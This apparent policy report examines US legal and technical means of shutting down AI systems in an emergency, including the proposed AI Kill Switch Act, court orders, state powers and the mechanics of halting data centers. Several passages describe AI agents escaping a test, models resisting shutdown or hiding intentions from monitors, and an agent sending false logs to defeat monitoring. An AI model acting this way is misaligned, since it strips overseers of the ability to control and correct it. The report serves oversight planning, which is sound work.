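Section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code is the closest thing in federal law to a shutdown power. After proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States", the President may order "the closing of any facility or station for wire communication" and the removal of its equipment. Congress added this power in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, extending a 1934 closure power that had covered only radio.

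Under the section, a national emergency is enough to invoke the power over radio stations, but the power over wire facilities, including the cables that almost every data center depends on, requires war or the threat of it. A cyberattack by a hostile state might justify proclaiming a threat of war, but a training accident in California would not. Commentators sometimes describe the section as if any national emergency were enough. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), for example, says that the powers apply during "wartime" or a "national emergency".

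Government lawyers would also have to show that a data center is a facility for wire communication. The statutory definition includes equipment "incidental" to sending signals by wire, so it plainly covers the routers that connect a data center to the internet. Closing those would cut off a model's users. It is much less clear that the definition covers a hall of AI chips, so training might continue, as it could under China's network limits.

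A corporation that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, which is too little to deter a large company. Individuals, including executives, can go to prison for up to a year, or up to 20 years if they meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The President can delegate most of these powers, and a standing executive order assigns them to the director of the White House science office, who could use them only after the President issues a proclamation.

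### Asking a judge

The Justice Department could ask a federal court for a temporary restraining order, which can last up to 14 days unless the judge renews it. In an urgent case, a judge can grant one within hours and without hearing from the other side. The order binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant disobey it, so an order against a cloud company's customer might also cover the cloud company.

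The government needs a legal claim, and federal law lets the Attorney General sue to stop wire fraud that is under way or about to happen. In 2011 the Justice Department used this power against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. A judge let it take over the criminals' control servers and send infected machines a command to stop the malware. A similar order could work against criminals who run AI agents from rented machines.

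Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes such cases more likely by directing the Attorney General to prioritise crimes in which people use AI to break into computers. These crimes require intent, so if a model broke out of a test against its developer's wishes, prosecutors might have nobody to charge. No federal law forbids training a dangerous model in secret, so they would have an even weaker case against a developer that was doing so but had harmed nobody.

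### How long an unlawful order could stand

The leading case on emergency seizures began on April 8, 1952, when President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. A strike was hours away, and Truman feared it would cut off weapons for the war in Korea. The companies sued at once. The next day, a judge refused to block the seizure. Another judge ruled against Truman three weeks later, but an appeals court suspended that ruling almost immediately. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the President had no power to seize the mills without authority from Congress.

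Two laws of the time let the government take property, including the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. The court refused to let the President rely on a general emergency power instead. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which later courts have treated as the main test, that the President's power is greatest with the support of Congress and weakest against its will. Congress has neither approved nor forbidden an AI freeze, so an order would probably fall between the two. A company's lawyers could argue that the President's power is at its weakest here because Congress deliberately let the requisition power expire.

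The *Youngstown* decision would make it hard to defend a freeze based only on the President's constitutional role. It is less of an obstacle to an order based on a statute, even on a strained reading of one, because the dispute is then about what Congress meant.

Two courts reached opposite results in 2026 over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defense work. The dispute began after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. A California judge temporarily blocked one designation on March 26, about a month after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the policy. In August the court found that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the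 company's speech.

The appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force while it considered the case, and upheld it two to one on September 25. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). Any developer can influence its own models, so the government could use similar reasoning against other developers. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

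Neither designation ordered anyone to stop computing, but the rulings suggest that judges will defer more to the government when they see a security judgement under a statute, and less when they see evidence that officials wanted to punish a critic. A government with a record of quarrels with one developer would therefore find it harder to defend an emergency order against that developer, even if the danger were real.

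The table compares these cases with three other government orders.

| Order | First ruling against it | How long it stayed in force |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | After about three weeks, soon suspended | 55 days |
| TikTok download ban, 2020 | Nine days after Commerce set it out | Never took effect |
| Tariffs under IEEPA, 2025 | After almost four months, soon suspended | Over a year |
| California designation case, 2026 | After about four weeks | About four weeks |
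| Washington designation case, 2026 | None | Still in force in mid-November |
| Export letter to Anthropic, 2026 | None | Fully lifted after 19 days |

A judge can therefore block an order within days or weeks, but an appeals court may let the order stay in effect for months. These cases are few and differ widely, so they give only a rough range. In the first day or two of an emergency, the courts would probably not stop a freeze unless the order were plainly baseless or the company had warning of it. They would be a much greater obstacle to a freeze the government wanted to keep in place for a year.

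The threat of a lawsuit could still slow the decision, because officials will want an order that courts would uphold. If the government later lost, it might also have to pay for some of the damage. Section 606, for example, entitles owners to "just compensation" when the government uses or controls their facilities.

A company might also bring a First Amendment challenge, arguing that a model or its answers are protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The free-speech argument seems stronger against a ban on publishing weights than against an order to switch off chips.

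### What the states could do

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. They normally have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours to notify an authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model.

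New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law relies on disclosure and reporting. Both laws could help officials detect a problem sooner, though someone else would have to act on the report.

A less obvious option is for governors to use their general emergency powers. States have a broad authority to protect public safety that the federal government lacks. California's emergency law lists "cyberterrorism" as a cause of an emergency and lets the governor commandeer private property. In March 2020 the governor used emergency powers to close most nonessential workplaces across the state on the same day. Nobody has tried such an order on a data center, and it would apply only within the governor's state.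 Closing Colossus 2 would require an order from the governor of Tennessee, and stopping a model that ran in ten states might require orders from all ten governors.

Texas has gone furthest in preparing to cut power to large data centers, though its aim is to protect the grid. Under SB 6, a 2025 law, customers that use at least 75 megawatts and connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator orders involuntary power cuts.

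An AI emergency alone would not trigger the Texas law. If AI agents attacked the state's grid and caused a shortage, utilities could cut off large data centers to save electricity, whether or not those sites were running the agents. The servers might also keep working, because many data centers have backup generators and the law encourages their use during shortages. Texas could extend the law to AI emergencies without waiting for new equipment, because the switches for disconnecting data centers will already be in place.

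### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

The June 2 executive order created a way for the government to examine powerful models before release. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Developers can also ask about models still under development, so officials may learn of a dangerous one early.

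The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Jones Walker argues that the framework lacks "the ability to say no", which the firm considers the difference between oversight and observation. The firm also notes that the administration cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and sees this as evidence that officials did not expect the review to improve safety much.

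Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). The export-control letter to Anthropic came ten days after the order. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it limited the launch to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved an open launch. Conner reasons that complying with a request is no longer voluntary once companies have seen what happens to a developer that refuses.

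Jones Walker and Conner describe different sources of power. The framework cannot block a release, but the officials who run it can threaten to use export controls. Conner's argument is persuasive for releases, although one 12-day delay is limited evidence and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

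Informal pressure is also hard to review. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the executive order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. A company that agrees to a request has little to challenge, and its customers may never learn why a service disappeared.

### The fastest and the broadest powers

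An export-control letter is the fastest formal tool, because it is binding on receipt and requires neither a presidential proclamation nor a judge's approval. It works best against a closed model with foreign users. A restraining order might take only a few hours longer and could cover purely domestic activity, but the government would first have to identify a law that had been broken.

Section 606 could disrupt the most machines, since the President could use it to close any wire facility in the country. But it requires at least a threat of war, and closing a building might not stop the chips inside. The allocation power in the Defense Production Act is probably the broadest option for freezing domestic training in peacetime, though it is also one of the least certain.

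A phone call from the White House can be quicker than any of these, and officials can use it to ask for things that no statute clearly covers, such as a pause in training. They would need to call only five to nine companies, and each has reasons to stay on good terms with the government, which buys its services and controls its exports. But a company can refuse, as Anthropic did in June when officials asked it to pause its release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

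A formal order under the Defense Production Act also protects a company from damages if it breaks contracts to comply. A cloud provider that suspended thousands of customers after a telephone call might have to rely on the terms of its contracts instead. A cautious provider's lawyers could therefore ask for a written order, but the government would have no well-tested statute to cite for a freeze on domestic training.

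## Proposals for an American shutdown power and the case against them

Several members of Congress want to give the government a clear legal power to shut down AI systems. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) on July 23, 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop an AI system that the company offers to customers. The secretary could not use this power to stop the training of a new model, and the power might not have covered the incident that prompted the bill.

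### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill applies only to companies whose AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also run the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

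The $100 million test probably limits the bill to frontier models. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for an Nvidia B300 chip, $100 million pays for about 13.9 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 10,000 chips. But the amount of computing that $100 million buys changes with rental prices. A training run of 13.5 million chip-hours would have cost $104 million at the end of October and $97 million in late November, so officials would have to decide which day's price to use.

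Each covered company would have to be able to:

- stop the system's inference;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the secretary considers a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules. It would have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow the system, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies could face the duty three months before the standards were published.

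The secretary could issue an order only after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
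- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so an order could come earlier than the words "has occurred" suggest. If a model disabled its monitoring software, the secretary could act before anyone was hurt. But if attackers used a model that followed their instructions to attack a power grid, officials might have to wait until deaths or damage reached the threshold. The bill also would not have supported the June order against Anthropic, because the report behind that order described a way to bypass a model's safeguards, which is a risk but not yet an incident.

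After receiving an order, the company must save the model weights and operating records, warn users where feasible and confirm that it has obeyed. Officials then verify compliance using an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection, and the secretary reports to Congress.

| Step | Time limit or penalty |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company confirms that it has obeyed an order | As soon as practicable |
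| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Secretary decides | Five days after the request; silence counts as a refusal |
| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington for review | 60 days after the order |
| Fine for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day |
| Fine for other violations | Up to $2 million a day |

The larger fine would deter some companies more than others. A system that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day, far less than the fine. One that earned $20 billion a year would bring in about $55 million a day, so its owner could defy the order, pay the maximum and still take in more than it paid. CISA could impose the fine only after notice and a hearing. The secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that then defied a court order would face much more serious consequences.

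### Training runs, new models and other gaps

The capabilities the bill requires concern inference and access, and it covers only systems that a company already offers to others. It therefore does not cover a model still in training, even if engineers see the model trying to escape. This is a serious omission because a training run at one known site is among the easiest things to freeze.

The revenue test could also exempt the newest models. A model launched in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so on a strict reading its developer would not be covered until 2027 at the earliest. The bill requires CISA to revise the main definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so CISA could fix this by treating a company's successive models as one technology.

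The bill would let the secretary issue orders only to covered companies, which would not include firms that merely rent out machines. If OpenAI lost control of its systems, the secretary could not use the bill to make CoreWeave switch off the chips that OpenAI rents from it. Officials would need a court order or CoreWeave's cooperation.

Lieu has said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem", according to an article published by his office. The bill's literal text might still cover a hosting company that earned $500 million a year from one such model, but it would not cover private copies.

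Under the bill, a company is not in violation if a technical defect causes a failure and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A kill switch could fail when officials needed it, and the company might owe nothing. The bill also sets no expiry date for a shutdown order and no conditions for restarting the system, apart from the company's right to ask for reconsideration or go to court.

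### Testing the bill against the incident behind it

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons why the bill might not have applied to the breach. The breach began during a structured test, which the bill excludes, and it involved a model OpenAI had not released.

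The testing exclusion may not cover agents that are inside another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as testing in a controlled environment. The secretary could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left that environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it.

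The bill is harder to apply to the unreleased model. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the agent combined the unreleased model with OpenAI's GPT, which customers could already use. The secretary might have been able to stop the GPT part, but that would have shut down a popular product because of a laboratory incident.

Even with better wording, an order would probably have come too late. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) supports the bill by noting that the models "roamed the internet unchecked for four days". But during that time nobody knew whom to order. The bill would then have given the company another 15 days to report. The company could therefore have lawfully waited until 19 days after the incident began to tell the government, although it might well have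 reported sooner.

The incident is better evidence for watching AI systems closely during tests than for a new power to shut them down. Once OpenAI knew the agents were its own, it had good reason to stop them without being ordered to.

### Other proposals and where they stand

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The company would decide when to use it, so the bill, which appears to be S. 5417, would give the government no power to order a shutdown. On September 16 Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence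 risks* (2026). Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay.

In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government would use a power to block a release before the public can use a model, when few copies exist, so it could reach a larger share of them than an order issued after an incident.

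Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed a bill that would go much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also temporarily pause advanced AI development, which is closer to a long freeze on training than to an emergency stop.

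Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed legislation that would cover training without imposing a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November 2026, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On-site evaluators could notice a problem during training, whereas H.R. 9917 would leave that to the company. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

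| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Training | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Not covered | In a House committee, late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Aimed at models for sale | Blocked in the Senate, September 16 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal government | Aimed at releases | Under negotiation, mid-September |
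| Sanders bill | A ban, with a new department to enforce it | Covered | Unveiled September 23 |
| Amodei's plan | Federal government | Covered | A proposal, not a bill |

Feldgoise and colleagues list two other recent proposals. Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, has introduced another kill-switch bill in the House. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. Such an order can direct state agencies, but a permanent duty on private companies would normally require a state law. Congress could override that law, as the Senate draft would.

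None of the federal bills seems close to passing, even though Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown in September. Kennedy saw "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, was also pessimistic, as quoted in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026): "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

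Lieu wants the House to pass H.R. 9917 in the last weeks of this Congress. If it does not become law by early January, it will expire and Lieu will have to introduce it again. Its prospects in the House should then improve, because Democrats will control the chamber and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, Broadband Breakfast reports.

### The case for a standing power

Supporters mainly argue that a shutdown power would allow a faster response. The campaign group ControlAI, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, warns that a developer who noticed a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. It adds that a government has no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once.

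The June order gives some support to this argument, because officials took more than four hours after their ultimatum to send Anthropic a formal letter. A standing power could have prevented most of that delay if lawyers spent the afternoon looking for a legal basis, but it would have prevented much less if officials were still arguing about whether to act.

A statute would also set out companies' duties. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called H.R. 9917 a "commonsense safeguard". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models. The bill does not protect a company from customers who sue over the interruption, whereas the Defense Production Act does for orders under that law.

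The last advantage is practice. Refineries and chemical plants have long used safety systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous, and Feldgoise and colleagues offer them as a precedent for AI. The comparison supports preparing in advance, since engineers design these systems before an emergency. But a refinery's system reacts to sensors that measure pressure or heat, while the secretary would have to judge whether a model had "concealed an intention". H.R. 9917 also requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but does not expressly require them to test it. CISA could require drills through its rules, but without them nobody would have practised the procedure.

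### Misuse, disruption and other objections

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They cite a Politico poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. Voters may want action, but the poll does not show whom Congress should trust with the power.

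A president could use a shutdown power to punish a company that had offended the administration. H.R. 9917 gives the decision to a secretary, who is a political appointee. The two officials the secretary must consult also work for the president, and neither can veto the order. The California ruling against the Pentagon in August showed that this danger is real.

Supporters can reply that officials already have a shutdown power with fewer safeguards, since they can send an export-control letter like the one in June. H.R. 9917 would at least require a report to Congress and allow court review. But it would leave the export-control power intact, so an official who found the new trigger too narrow could send another letter. The bill would protect much better against misuse if it made its own procedure the only way to stop a domestic model in an emergency.

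Congress could also give someone outside the Department of Homeland Security a say in the decision. It could require a second signature from an outside official, which need not take long if both people are always on call, or it could let an order lapse after three days unless a judge confirmed it. The company would stop the system before contesting the order, so the judge's review would not delay the emergency response. Under the present text, the secretary reviews the department's own order, and the appeals court has no deadline for ruling. A mistaken order could keep a service offline for weeks, and the bill offers no compensation.

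A shutdown would also harm people who depend on the system. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. H.R. 9917 would not directly apply to most such software, because few medical products meet its thresholds, but a product built on a covered model would stop working when the model did. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* treats the bill as a risk for the executives who run companies' computer systems. The best answer to this objection is to begin with the narrowest effective measure. The bill requires an order to be proportionate and directs CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and a move to backup systems or earlier versions of a model. A hospital would still need to arrange its own backup beforehand, because nothing guarantees it advance notice.

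The definition of an incident is vague in places. It covers a system that acts against instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define, or hides an "intention", which investigators may be unable to establish. An aggressive official could apply these terms to an ordinary malfunction. Congress could narrow the trigger to events that engineers can confirm, such as a model copying its weights without permission or disabling a shutdown command. It should be cautious about using damage as the trigger instead, because adding up $100 million in losses could take weeks.

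Attackers might also try to use the switch. A 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, argues that mandatory kill switches would bring about the disaster they are meant to prevent. Anyone who stole the right credentials or forged a government order could shut down a model that thousands of businesses use. The risk would be greater with a remote switch that officials could operate themselves. H.R. 9917 would leave the controls with the company and have the secretary send an order, so it would not create a government-held switch for hackers to take over. Developers' existing ability to withdraw their own models is already worth attacking. Under either design, the company would need a reliable way to check that an order was genuine, which the bill does not mention.

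A country that stops its AI systems may fall behind one that does not. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the argument that superintelligences built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. Americans make the same argument about China. This argument is strong against a long, one-sided ban on training, but weak against suspending a single service for a few days while engineers repair it. Because H.R. 9917 does not cover training, a developer under an order could keep working on its next model. Amodei's proposed wait would put American developers at a greater disadvantage. Ninety days is about half the time that the Chinese developer Moonshot usually takes between major models, so the United States would have a strong reason to seek similar limits in China.

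### Who decides and who can carry out the order

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would stop it. This is mostly true of H.R. 9917. The bill would shorten the decision by naming an official and a legal standard, but its 15-day reporting limit would do little to help detection, and it does not require companies to keep someone on call to receive an order.

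It does deal with execution and verification, though only in outline. Companies would have to maintain the four capabilities, and officials would have to check that an order had worked. For a closed model on the developer's own service, these requirements might save little time, because Anthropic obeyed the June letter within hours without any such law. They would save more time for a company that had never built a quick way to suspend its service. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, deals with incident reporting and outside audits, so it might help more with detection, but it would not solve the problem of finding someone able to stop the machines.

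Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which that problem is severe. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends back false logs so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

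H.R. 9917 would probably fail here even after investigators understood what was happening. The firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the agent, so the secretary could not give it an order. The bill might cover the developer, but the developer could not carry out an order. It would not cover the data center operator, which could switch off the machines. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route would be through the courts if the companies did not act voluntarily. Congress could make this faster by letting the secretary order whoever controls the machines to stop them, regardless of revenue. This would extend the power to many small operators, and Congress would have to decide whether they must also prepare for a shutdown.

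## How fast data centers can be stopped in practice

Whoever controls the machines in an AI data center can usually stop them within minutes. An engineer can end a training run with one command and lock out a model's users with another. A government that has to work against the operator will need much longer, because backup batteries and generators keep the machines running when the grid supply is cut.

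### Stopping a training run

A program called a scheduler assigns work to the chips in a cluster. To stop a training run, an engineer cancels the job in the scheduler. The scheduler then signals the training software on every server to close down, waits, and kills whatever is still running. Slurm and Kubernetes, two widely used schedulers, both wait 30 seconds by default. The chips then sit idle, but the servers stay on, so the operator can restart the run almost as easily as stop it.

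When a training run stops, its progress up to the last checkpoint remains saved on storage separate from the chips. For a model with a trillion parameters, a checkpoint takes up roughly 12 terabytes, several times as much as the finished weights, because it also holds data the training software needs to resume. If the engineer stopping the run can wait a few minutes, the software can save a new checkpoint first, and the company loses almost no progress.

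Developers are used to stopping and restarting large training runs because breakdowns are common. While training Llama 3 in 2024, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Most were caused by faulty hardware or software, and a few were for planned maintenance. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the period on useful training.

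The cost of a halt depends mainly on how long it lasts. Suppose 100,000 chips are training a model, the software saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, and a chip-hour costs $2 (an assumed price). A halt without warning falls, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys 15 minutes of work:

100,000 chips × 0.25 hours = 25,000 chip-hours

25,000 chip-hours × $2 = $50,000

The idle chips soon cost much more than that:

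100,000 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $4.8 million a day

| Length of halt | Lost work | Idle chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $50,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 day | $50,000 | $4.8 million | about $4.9 million |
| 14 days | $50,000 | $67.2 million | about $67 million |
| 90 days | $50,000 | $432 million | about $432 million |

A one-day halt would add about 1% to the cost of a 90-day run on these chips. A company that thinks the danger may be real has little financial reason to refuse, and refusing could hurt its reputation more than the halt would hurt its budget. A 90-day halt would double the cost and let rivals who kept training pull ahead, giving the company good reason to sue, lobby for an exemption or move the checkpoint to another country. A government may therefore meet more resistance when it extends a halt than when it first orders one.

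The $2 price is low for the newest chips. At the late-November rental price of an Nvidia B300, each idle day would cost about $17 million. If the order covered only training, the company could recover much of that money by using the chips for inference. But the freeze would also be harder to check, since the chips would still be busy.

### Stopping a model in use

A popular model runs as many copies in several regions, so no single switch can turn it off, as Axios points out. Engineers would normally begin at the gateway, the software that checks whether each request comes from a valid account. They can set it to refuse all requests for the model, and new requests start to fail once the change reaches every region.

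Engineers usually "drain" a server before switching it off, sending it no new work and letting it finish what it has. A chatbot finishes an answer in seconds or minutes, but an AI agent can work for hours, so in an emergency engineers would have to cut its job short. They would then clear the model's weights from the chips' memory and shut down or reassign the servers, one region after another. Someone must also repeat the process at any cloud company that sells access to the model through its own platform, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's models.

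Accidental outages show roughly how fast a large service can stop when nobody has to decide to shut it down. The first three rows below are based on the companies' own accounts.

| Event | What stopped | Time to stop | Time until service returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta network failure, October 2021 | Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Minutes | About 6 hours |
| OpenAI software error, December 2024 | ChatGPT and access for developers | Less than half an hour | About 4 hours |
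| Google Cloud error, June 2025 | Many cloud services worldwide | Minutes | Up to 7 hours or so |
| Anthropic's withdrawal, June 2026 | Two models | 4.5 hours after the formal letter | Up to 19 days |

During the Google outage, engineers also made a deliberate worldwide change, using an emergency switch they call a red button to turn off the faulty part of the system. They had the switch ready about 25 minutes after the trouble began and active everywhere after 40 minutes. Anthropic took much longer to withdraw its models, and software alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The company may have spent part of the time studying the letter or warning customers.

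Cutting off a data center's network can also lock out the engineers who run it, as happened in Meta's outage. An engineer's command during routine maintenance disconnected the company's data centers from each other and from the internet. The engineers lost their remote tools and had to send people to the buildings, where tight security slowed them down. Network limits such as those in China's Cybersecurity Law could lock out an AI company's engineers in the same way.

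Customers' dependence on AI is often the biggest obstacle to a quick stop. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes how power grids, transport and communications in the United States increasingly rely on AI for their core operations. The failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power or water, which is more serious than the needless fraud alert a customer might get when a bank's model fails. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in. Data centers in turn need electricity and telecommunications. A freeze that disabled software on the grid could therefore cause some of the damage that officials wanted to prevent.

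In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but hospitals had to postpone operations, and some organisations took days to recover. Although that failure involved ordinary software rather than AI, a hospital that used a model to sort emergency patients or check prescriptions would face a similar problem if the model were shut off without notice.

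Restricting a model before withdrawing it can limit the harm. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's options into five groups: blocking users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. In one of its scenarios, criminals misuse a model through automated agents, and the developer cuts the number of requests users can make each hour. The developer exempts approved customers in emergency services and the energy sector, and helps other safety-critical customers move to a different system. The paper recommends that developers arrange such fallbacks in advance and include the right to restrict service in their contracts.

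Exempting customers such as hospitals from a freeze works well when the danger comes from particular users, because a hospital is unlikely to be one of them, but badly when the model itself is the danger. Every exempt customer needs servers with the weights loaded, so the model keeps running, and anyone who steals a hospital's password can use it. A hospital that can switch to another model or go back to paper for a day needs no exemption, so a freeze can cover more customers if they prepare for one.

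### Cutting the power from outside

If the operator refuses to act or can't be reached, officials may consider having the power company cut the electricity. A utility can disconnect a large customer within minutes by opening a switch, but at many data centers the computers would keep running without interruption.

When grid power is cut, batteries take over within a fraction of a second. They typically last five to fifteen minutes, which is long enough for diesel generators to start and take up the load, usually in under a minute. The generators run until their fuel is gone. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for two or three days.

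Trucks can then bring more diesel. A generator burns roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so a site that draws 100 megawatts would use 7,000 gallons an hour, or close to one full tanker truck every hour. Police could easily stop that many trucks at the gate, but the site could keep running until its tanks were empty. With 48 hours of fuel and 100,000 chips, it could do another 4.8 million chip-hours of work.

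Sites with their own power plants are harder still to cut off. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines supply the expansion of SpaceX's Colossus complex. Disconnecting the site from the grid would not stop those turbines. Officials would also have to get the gas company to close a valve. That could work faster than waiting for diesel to run out, because turbines that run on pipeline gas usually have little fuel stored on site.

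Backup equipment sometimes fails. Training makes a data center's power demand swing rapidly, and *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that these swings are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out. A power cut might therefore stop some sites sooner than their designs suggest, but officials could not know in advance which ones.

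Some new training sites deliberately go without most of their backup power. Microsoft said in November 2025 that a reliable grid connection let it do without generators and backup batteries for the AI chips at its Fairwater data center in Atlanta. This is reasonable for training because the company loses only the work done since the last checkpoint in a blackout, but a power cut would stop those chips at once. Cutting the grid supply is therefore likely to work better against a dedicated training site than against one that serves customers around the clock, although officials would need to know how each site is built.

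The quickest way to cut all power to a data center is from inside, where an electrician can open the breakers between the servers and every source of electricity, including the batteries and generators. Some data halls also have an emergency power-off button so that firefighters can enter safely. An official with a court order, accompanied by the operator's electrician, could stop a hall in minutes, though traveling to the site would probably take longer.

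### When northern Virginia's data centers left the grid

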